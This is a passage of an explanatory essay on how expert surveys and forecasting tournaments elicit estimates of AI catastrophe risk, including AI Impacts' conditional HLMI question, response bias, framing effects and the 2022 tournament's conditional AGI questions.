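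A good track record doesn't help much either, because ordinary forecasts are a poor test of skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. So a forecaster could overstate very small risks for a whole career without anybody noticing.

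Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of AI risk as an academic activity, and say that better evidence could in theory change their minds. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom based on guesses. This objection is particularly strong for conditional questions, because they found that the tournament forecasters' reasoning relied on speculation rather than quantitative models, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

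They also doubt that "arrival" refers to any single event. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had succeeded. They see no comparable threshold for AI, because its effects depend on what people build around it and how much people allow it to do. A system's *capability* is its ability to solve tasks, while its *power* is its ability to change its environment, and people decide how much power to give it. A respondent who knows only that AGI exists therefore doesn't know how much power people have given it.

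Narayanan went further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers. He argued that none of these four kinds of progress implies any of the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that can do a range of economically valuable tasks, and superintelligence. "Assume AGI" therefore leaves open which of them have arrived.

The objection about reliability matters less when the aim is to find out why someone's estimate is low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the tournament's numbers mostly reflect how much different groups of participants worry about AI. Nadia's 20% and Ben's 0.4% could both be terrible forecasts and still show that her doubts are about timing and his are about danger, though that doesn't make either number a good basis for a law.

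The strongest reply on policy comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible. But a government still has to decide whether to go beyond those policies, and that depends on how seriously it takes the danger.

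The AI Futures Project also defends the idea of superintelligence with an argument that applies to AGI. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though there is no single correct measure of size. A survey could likewise describe AI so far beyond human ability that nobody would dispute the label. That description would specify what the system can do, but not how much power people have given it. The survey could add that the AI runs armies and power grids without supervision, for instance. But Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic largely because they think people can avoid handing over such control, so the question would assume away one of their main reasons for thinking AI safe.

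Narayanan and Kapoor do make conditional judgments in words. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would undermine their view, but note in the Asterisk essay that the view might remain useful if AGI came gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This resembles Dev's pattern, in which only early arrival raises the estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor are saying that their framework would fail, not that catastrophe would become likely.

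Their writing also shows that slow change can't be their only reason for thinking catastrophe unlikely. The guide separates their economic argument, that AI will spread slowly, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use AI before companies adopt it. The paper relies instead on stronger defences, such as more secure software and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A survey that recorded their refusal to give a number as a blank would miss this. It could instead ask people who refuse which developments would make them more worried, and whether an earlier arrival of AGI is one of them.

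## What do the AI Impacts surveys ask researchers to assume?

Thousands of AI researchers have put numbers on the risk from AI in surveys by AI Impacts. The surveys' conditional question asks them to assume only that HLMI, meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, "will at some point exist", with no date given. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts: extremely good, good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance and extremely bad.

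### What respondents see

In the questionnaire for the second survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this question is in the third of seven parts. By then, respondents have said when they expect HLMI, or when they expect machines to be able to do every human occupation. The definition of HLMI appears again above the question, with instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

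The second instruction means HLMI could exist while most employers still hired people. Respondents have to decide for themselves how widely people would use the machines and how much power people would give them, the two things Narayanan and Kapoor think matter most.

Only the question about timing includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The survey's timelines therefore leave out the chance that a war or another disaster stops AI research. Anyone who multiplied the survey's chance of arrival by the conditional risk to get a total risk would probably be using too high a chance of arrival.

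AI Impacts also asks some respondents what would happen within set periods after HLMI arrives. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median probability of 10% that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. Many respondents may therefore have been thinking of machines much more capable than HLMI when they judged its long-run impact.

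### Earlier surveys

The wording goes back to a 2012–2013 expert survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Their HLMI only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much weaker requirement than AI Impacts' "every task". The two definitions are easy to mix up, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the older one when it describes the 2023 results.

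AI Impacts and its collaborators first ran their survey in 2016, with 352 respondents. Another team asked the same impact question in 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and recontacted the 2016 respondents.

| Year | Respondents | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
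|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524, plus 84 from 2016 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% |

A change of definition probably doesn't explain the lower figure for 2019. For new respondents, HLMI meant machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and people might well consider such machines less dangerous. But those who had also answered in 2016 saw the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how good they expected the overall impact to be. The gap is also smaller in the means, which for the worst outcome were 7% in 2019 and 9% in 2023. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 2%.

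Medians can also hide changes among the most worried respondents. The median probability for the worst outcome was the same in 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%.

### The 2023 survey

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It found about 20,000 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, more people responded when the group offered them $50, so it made the same offer to everyone. 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

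AI Impacts assigned many of the questions at random to keep the survey short and test the effect of wording. But everybody received the conditional question, and 2,704 people answered it. On average, they put 52% on the two good outcomes, 21% on the neutral one and 27% on the two bad ones. The mean probability they gave the worst outcome was 9% and the median was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

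Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

Each respondent also received one of three versions of the unconditional question about extinction or disempowerment, which differ in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
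| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question had the highest median, although loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The question also mentions "future advanced AI systems" as if they were certain to exist, so some respondents may have treated it as conditional.

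None of the four questions is about extinction alone. "Extremely bad" could cover other disasters, and the three questions in the table also include permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace, who has led all the AI Impacts surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that respondents may have assigned little of their probability to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments. Describing the 5% as a "risk of extinction" in a headline could therefore mislead readers.

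AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that the median for the first question in the table rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042. These figures don't show whether conditional risk also rose, because the extinction question doesn't assume HLMI.

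### Late is different from never

The phrase "will at some point exist" means respondents must assume that HLMI is possible. Some researchers doubt that it is, and a few answered the timing questions with "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years.

It is harder to say how much doubt the assumption removes, because the published timelines can't show how likely researchers think it is that HLMI will never come. To combine people's timelines, AI Impacts fits each person's answers with a type of smooth curve that always reaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same type, point out that this is wrong for anyone who thinks HLMI may never come.

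The assumption also does little to identify people whose estimates are low because they expect HLMI late. Nadia, the skeptic, gives advanced AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks it would be 20% likely to cause a catastrophe. If she is also 90% sure that it will arrive eventually, and her 20% applies whenever it does, she would answer 20% to the conditional question and about 18% to the first question in the table. Neither question has a deadline, so her expectation that HLMI will come late doesn't lower either answer. The answers are close because she has only a 10% doubt about whether it will ever come.

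If the unconditional question had a deadline of a hundred years, Nadia would give a figure well below 1%, and the gap between that and her 20% would show that timing was the reason. The third question in the table has such a deadline, but only about a quarter of respondents received it. Even for them, a gap could have other causes, because the two questions describe the bad outcome differently.

The conditional question also doesn't show which arrival date each respondent had in mind. In aggregate, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but individual forecasts varied widely. Someone who answered 5% could therefore have been thinking of an arrival within a few years or in the next century.

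### Do people with earlier timelines give higher risks?

AI Impacts has released the anonymous 2023 responses, so anyone can compare each person's timeline with their answer to the conditional question, but no published analysis seems to do this. Grace and colleagues compared the risk answers by region, seniority, type of employer and amount of prior thought, but not by timeline. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data with a focus on the timelines. The report came with open-source code for further analyses, according to *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*.

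The closest result comes from the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's answer about impact from −2 (certain of an extremely bad outcome) to 2 (certain of an extremely good one). They tested whether this score, along with background and the wording of the timing question, predicted when 289 researchers expected HLMI. Researchers who scored one point higher expected it about 3% sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

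This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Someone who puts 60% on an extremely good outcome, 20% on a neutral one and 20% on an extremely bad one gets the same score, 0.8, as someone who puts 80% on a mildly good outcome and 20% on a neutral one, although only the first person sees any risk of catastrophe. The researchers also warned that their model may have had too many variables for such a small sample. The AI safety leaders' answers from February 2026 did show a weak link between earlier dates and higher risks.

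The 2023 data would allow a much better test. They include 1,714 usable HLMI timelines, about six times as many as in the 2019 analysis, and nearly everyone who took the survey also answered the conditional question. An analyst could directly use the probability each respondent gave the worst outcome, instead of a score that combines all five outcomes.

The random assignment would also allow a test of whether thinking about an earlier date makes people more worried. Half of the respondents to the timing questions gave the number of years until HLMI reached certain probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for certain years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The groups should otherwise have similar views on average, so if earlier dates do increase worry, the first group should have given higher risk estimates.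 A lack of difference would be harder to interpret, since the format may have changed the dates people wrote down without changing what they pictured.

### Who answers the survey?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, which would make the risk figures too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that the surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make the timelines too short.

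Grace replied to the critics in October 2025. She considers 15% a normal response rate for such a large survey, and cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found an expected response rate of about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. It did name some of the organisers and link to earlier surveys, but when AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations in 2022, it saw no systematic effect on who responded.

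Grace explains that each version of the extinction question has fewer answers because AI Impacts randomly assigned it to only some respondents. Some critics had mistakenly thought that many respondents skipped the questions about extinction or left when they reached them. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the 5% who left had been the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

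Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and some have written to check that their colleagues received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only a little or very little, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that the headline figure did not come from a small group of committed activists.

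The appendix to the 2023 paper gives conflicting figures on how prior thought relates to answers to the conditional question, and one of them, 71%, is probably an error. One table reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave the worst outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Together, that would be about 1,000 people. But only about 1,000 respondents in total (38%) gave it 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody among the hundreds who had thought a moderate amount. Another table puts the median at 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less.

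AI Impacts can compare respondents with people who never responded only on public information. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of both groups and found that women, people in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part. Seniority made little difference to the risk answers. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, but those who did gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 10% compared with 5% for Europe and North America. Correcting for their lower response rate would, if anything, raise the overall estimate.

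These checks make a very large bias unlikely, but a moderate one would be enough to change the median. In the conditional question, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than 5%. If just over 51% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%. Respondents and non-respondents could easily differ this much even if they matched in age, region and seniority. Grace suggests testing for such a difference by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the additional respondents give different answers.

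The exact median is therefore less certain than the finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously. Whatever the non-respondents think, more than 1,500 people gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. However, Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer.

The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey, and the organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite, so the survey may increasingly miss the people who build the most advanced systems.

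## How much do wording and answer format change the numbers?

The survey's results would depend on how its questions were worded even if every researcher AI Impacts invited had taken part. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its meaning. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the version they saw.

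### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, the answer format alone moved the 50% date for HLMI from 17 years away to 34. The group with the earlier date was given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and answered with years. The other group was given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and answered with probabilities. Both formats describe the same probability curve, so two similar groups should have given roughly the same one.

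The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski reports that among respondents who named years, the median answer was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among those who named probabilities, the median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Answers about narrower milestones show the same pattern. When respondents were asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When respondents were asked for the year by which this would be 50% likely, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

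Grace and colleagues found later dates with the fixed-year format in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the effect isn't limited to one sample. We can't tell from the surveys which format better reflects what people believe, or whether they have a settled belief. Adamczewski notes that purists might say expert opinion is unstable rather than that experts disagree. The trend over time is more robust than the dates, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years that both formats combined gave in 2022.

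### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also varied the milestone. Most respondents forecast HLMI, which covers every *task*. Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 forecasts were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Yet an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

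Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That instruction is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for full automation within 50 years. If the instruction were the only difference, a typical respondent would have to think that a disruption big enough to stop automation was at least 80% likely.

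The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. If so, the same exercise might also lead to later HLMI forecasts.

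People who read about the survey mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Adamczewski treats the milestones as two framings of one question and pools the answers. Along with some changes to the statistics, this gives a 50% date of 2073.

### Dividing by a number that moves

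Dividing a person's estimate of total risk by their estimate of the chance of arrival gives an upper bound on conditional risk. This bound depends heavily on which version of the arrival question the person saw. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years at 1% and answers the arrival question as the median respondent did in 2023.

| Arrival question | Median answer | Chance of arrival within 20 years | Upper bound on conditional risk |
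|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, naming a year | 50% in 20 years | 50% | 2% |
| Every task, naming a probability | 30% within 20 years | 30% | 3.3% |
| Every occupation, naming a year | 10% in 40 years | At most 10% | At least 10% |
| Every occupation, naming a probability | 2% within 20 years | 2% | 50% |

The same 1% can reflect different views. In the first row, the researcher seems to agree with Ben, the skeptic who thinks advanced AI would be fairly safe. In the last row, the researcher could instead agree with Nadia, who thinks advanced AI would be dangerous but is unlikely to arrive.

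Wording and format distort a comparison between two people less when both answered the same version of the question. If the format halves both people's chances of arrival, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the share of their disagreement that the logarithmic method assigns to timing. But a format may not affect everyone equally, and an analyst who mixes answers from different versions will mistake part of the framing effect for a disagreement about timelines. Asking the conditional question directly avoids the division, although its wording can also change the answer.

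### How the number of boxes matters

Research on other subjects suggests that answers to the AI Impacts conditional question depend partly on how many outcomes it lists, which is five.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) that probability estimates lean toward an equal split among whichever possibilities the wording suggests. When people are asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and an equal split gives one half. When they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven possibilities, and an equal split gives one seventh, even though the event is the same. The effect is called partition dependence because the estimate depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

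In another of their experiments, people estimated an applicant's chance of a job offer after reading parts of a recommendation letter and learning that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a starting point of one in ten. Partition dependence can therefore occur even when people have some relevant information.

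These samples were small, with between 42 and 144 people in each experiment with a reported sample size. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans. The median for a hottest Sunday was about 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. For the job offer, the medians were 70% and 50%. They also asked whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday, where counting days suggests five sevenths, or 71%. The wording that suggested counting gave the higher median here, 71% against 60%, so it doesn't simply make people more cautious. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original, and two disappeared, one in estimates about a share price and the other in a choice between $10 for certain and a bet on the same share.

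Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), suggest that people start by splitting probability equally among the options and then adjust too little. They found that this bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but nobody has experience of how HLMI turns out in the long run.

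On the AI Impacts question, an equal split would put 20% on each of the five outcomes, including "extremely bad". Suppose a researcher privately considers that outcome 1% likely, but gives an answer weighted one-fifth toward the equal split and four-fifths toward that private belief. The researcher would answer 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%, close to the survey's median of 5%. If the only options were catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same researcher would put 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%, on catastrophe. If the survey instead divided "extremely bad" into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other disasters, making seven outcomes, the researcher would put a total of about 9.4% on those three.

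In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, which suggests two possibilities, was 16.2%. Partition dependence predicts a difference in this direction, but the two questions also describe the bad outcome differently, and their medians were both 5%. At least some researchers weren't drawn toward an equal split at all, since 36% put zero on one or both of the extreme outcomes. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged, so its data can't show how a different list of outcomes would affect the answers. Evidence from weather, sport and hiring makes it reasonable to infer that partition dependence affects the AI question too, but nobody can say how many percentage points it adds.

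The number of options listed could also distort the comparison that matters most for skeptics, between their unconditional and conditional answers. If the unconditional question suggests two possibilities and the conditional one lists five, the format pushes the unconditional answer up more. The conditional answer would then exceed the unconditional one by less than the person's beliefs imply, or even fall below it. A skeptic whose doubts are about timing could look like someone who thinks AI is safe.

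Another experiment by Fox suggests an error in the opposite direction. In *Partition-Edit-Count* (2004), Fox and Jonathan Levav found that people solving conditional probability problems seemed to divide the possibilities into cases, cross out those that the condition excluded, and count what was left. Someone asked about AI might think of three cases: no HLMI, HLMI that goes well, and HLMI that ends in catastrophe. Counting gives catastrophe a one in three chance. If told to assume HLMI, the person crosses out the first case, and the answer rises to one in two. An analyst would attribute the rise to doubt about timelines, although it comes only from counting. Few AI researchers can be doing exactly this, or their answers would be much higher than 5%, but a weaker version could still raise conditional answers a little.

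### Percentages or "1 in X"

The researchers who ran the 2022 tournament found by far the largest framing effect in a separate survey of college graduates. Some people estimated the risk of extinction in the usual way. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 5% in the first group and about 1 in 15 million in the second, a 750,000-fold difference.

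The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so finding out which explains the effect would require varying them separately. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), readers disagreed about which mattered more. One expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people see "1 in X" mostly with lotteries and other long shots, and percentages mostly with things like elections. Another suspected the examples, and suggested showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds, such as "1 in 2" for a coin landing tails.

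An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the same discussion, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but as another commenter replied, a smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000.

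In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds to the experiment. If a researcher's real estimate were 0.0001% and the survey seemed to want a whole number, they would naturally answer 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why anyone would answer 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were confused attempts to write tiny numbers. Grace adds that, as far as she knew in 2025, researchers had seen the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily better. If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI would probably have come across such examples and would give much lower numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

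Her first argument rules out rounding as an explanation for the 5%, but people may still have no definite number in mind until a format suggests one. The college graduates' median was 5% when they answered in percentages, while a similar group using the "1 in X" format said 1 in 15 million. Her last argument is stronger, though the people who have thought most about AI risk have probably read more arguments for it than lists of rare accidents. Given this result, we can't safely treat the public's 5% as a belief about extinction. AI researchers' answers might also depend on the format, but no one has tried the "1 in X" version on them.

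Rounding is still a problem for low estimates, and Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects a median of 5%, but it can hide the difference a conditional question is meant to measure. A skeptic might believe that the total risk is 0.001% and the conditional risk is 0.5%. If they enter 1% both times because it is the lowest whole number above zero, assuming arrival seems to make no difference, when it actually multiplies their estimate by 500. A format that lets people write "1 in 100,000" and "1 in 200" would show the difference, provided it uses the same examples for both questions.

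### Does "assume" make people more worried?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he argues that the survey's framing promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any result from them could support alarming conclusions.

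Logically, answering a question that assumes something doesn't commit anyone to believing it. Respondents were free to put 0% on "extremely bad", and a median of 0% would have been hard to present as alarming. Dietterich is right that someone could quote the conditional 5% without its condition, but that would be a fault in the reporting. It is harder to answer the psychological objection that people who briefly assume something may come away believing it more.

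Experiments on other subjects support this. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll described asking some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People then considered the result they had imagined more likely. Derek Koehler reviewed many such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), including ones in which people explained why something might be true. He concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, even temporarily, raises their confidence in it. While they do so, they interpret the evidence in light of that hypothesis and neglect the alternatives.

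"Assume that HLMI will at some point exist" is a task of this kind, but it makes people treat as true that HLMI arrives, not that it causes a catastrophe. The effects of these two assumptions are separate and would show up in different places.

If the assumption makes arrival seem more likely, the conditional answer need not change, because the question already sets aside doubts about arrival. The effect would appear in later answers about timelines or total risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the timing questions come first, so the assumption can't have shortened those forecasts. But the unconditional question about extinction or disempowerment comes at the end, and some respondents may have given a higher answer because they had just imagined a world with HLMI. If so, the gap between a skeptic's conditional and unconditional answers would be too small. Neither Carroll nor Koehler studied AI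 forecasts, so this remains an inference. AI Impacts could test it by asking a random half of its respondents the extinction question first.

A higher estimate of *catastrophe* would have to come from something else in the survey. The conditional question gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, which may lead people to picture it, but it also gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good one. The effects of imagining both might cancel out. The direct question mentions only catastrophe, so imagination should raise its answers more. Partition dependence predicts the same thing, so we can't tell from the direct question's higher mean which of the two caused it.

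An analyst could run a better test with AI Impacts' public data. Before reaching the conditional question, a random half of the 2023 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. If picturing such scenarios makes people judge the risk to be higher, this half should have assigned a higher probability to "extremely bad" than the other half did.

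The surveys show one effect of wording on researchers' risk estimates, a higher median when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Some respondents may have read that version as assuming advanced AI, in which case the difference reflects uncertainty about whether advanced AI will arrive. Or a named cause may be easier to imagine, which would fit Koehler's account. Other wording changes had no effect. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems in a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and their answers were no different.

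*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a much stronger intervention. At Harvard in March 2026, an audience heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could cause extinction, and then heard counterarguments in a moderated conversation. Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the mean estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

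This is weak support for Dietterich. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree. They also heard arguments for an hour, whereas the AI Impacts survey gives respondents a single sentence. The audience may have changed their minds because the arguments were good, which would not be a bias. The question was also unconditional, so the rise could come from a belief that dangerous AI is more likely to arrive, that it is more dangerous, or both. The difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a bare assumption would have little effect on researchers who already have firm views, but many of the AI Impacts respondents had thought little about the subject.

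Carlsmith had the opposite worry, that people underestimate what would follow from an assumption because they don't imagine it fully enough. Both problems could affect the same answer, and adding detail to fix the second might make the first worse. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking the survey, told Scientific American that it didn't make clear what the hypothetical AI could do, when it would arrive or how it would cause extinction. Supplying those details would make the question much easier to answer, but it would also give respondents a vivid story of human extinction just before they judged how likely it is.

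## What did tournament forecasters answer when told to assume AGI by 2070?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave people far more time to think about AI risk than a survey does. From June until 31 October, 169 forecasters made and could revise forecasts about long-term risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, along with dozens of shorter-term events. The questions that assumed AGI appeared only in a survey afterwards.

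### The tournament and the follow-up survey

Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others specialised in fields such as nuclear weapons or biology.

The institute couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. Those who scored best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. It isn't clear that skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting the next century. Superforecasters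 beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

Months of debate changed few minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Later results haven't settled whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

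The follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. This time forecasters worked alone and had no financial incentive to be accurate. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions. They assumed AGI by 2070 and estimated the "probability of human extinction" by 2100 or by 2200, depending on the question. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI with an equally profound effect. A parallel version of the questions assumed transformative AI (TAI), defined by GDP growth.

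OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, soon after the survey opened, so a change in forecasts between the tournament and the survey could reflect news about AI as well as the assumption of AGI. Superforecasters' general outlook seems to have hardly changed, judging by one question that the institute asked both times. Hadshar reports that they put the chance of growth passing the TAI threshold by 2100 at 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey.

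### Essay prizes with the same condition

The survey's definition of AGI repeats several phrases from the essay competition that Beckstead announced for the Future Fund in September 2022, so the institute probably borrowed the definition from there. The competition and Carlsmith's report both use the same 2070 deadline as the survey. Beckstead considered the report's probabilities reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall.

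The competition treated timing and danger as separate propositions, so someone with a strong argument about timelines didn't need a view on whether AGI would be dangerous. Entrants could win $1.5 million by moving either Beckstead's 15% conditional risk or the 20% chance of AGI by 2043 below 3% or above 75%.

Readers could still combine the estimates of timing and danger into one probability. Hadshar assumed that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line between Beckstead's estimates of 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, which gives about 39% by 2070. Multiplying this by Beckstead's 15% estimate of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 gives a 5.8% chance that both happen. If essays had moved all three of Beckstead's estimates down to the lowest thresholds for a $500,000 prize, the same calculation would have given 1.4%.

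The Future Fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt before the competition ended, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prize money. It separated the questions more strictly by requiring each essay to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The panel's employees all worked for one organisation that took AI risk seriously, yet their answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on timing and from about 5% to 50% on danger. The highest answer was 4.5 times the lowest on timing and ten times the lowest on danger.

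Both competitions specified loss of control over AGI as the cause of the catastrophe. The survey question didn't specify a cause, which makes its results harder to interpret.

### The medians

The table gives the survey's conditional medians, with the same people's tournament forecasts in the top row for comparison.

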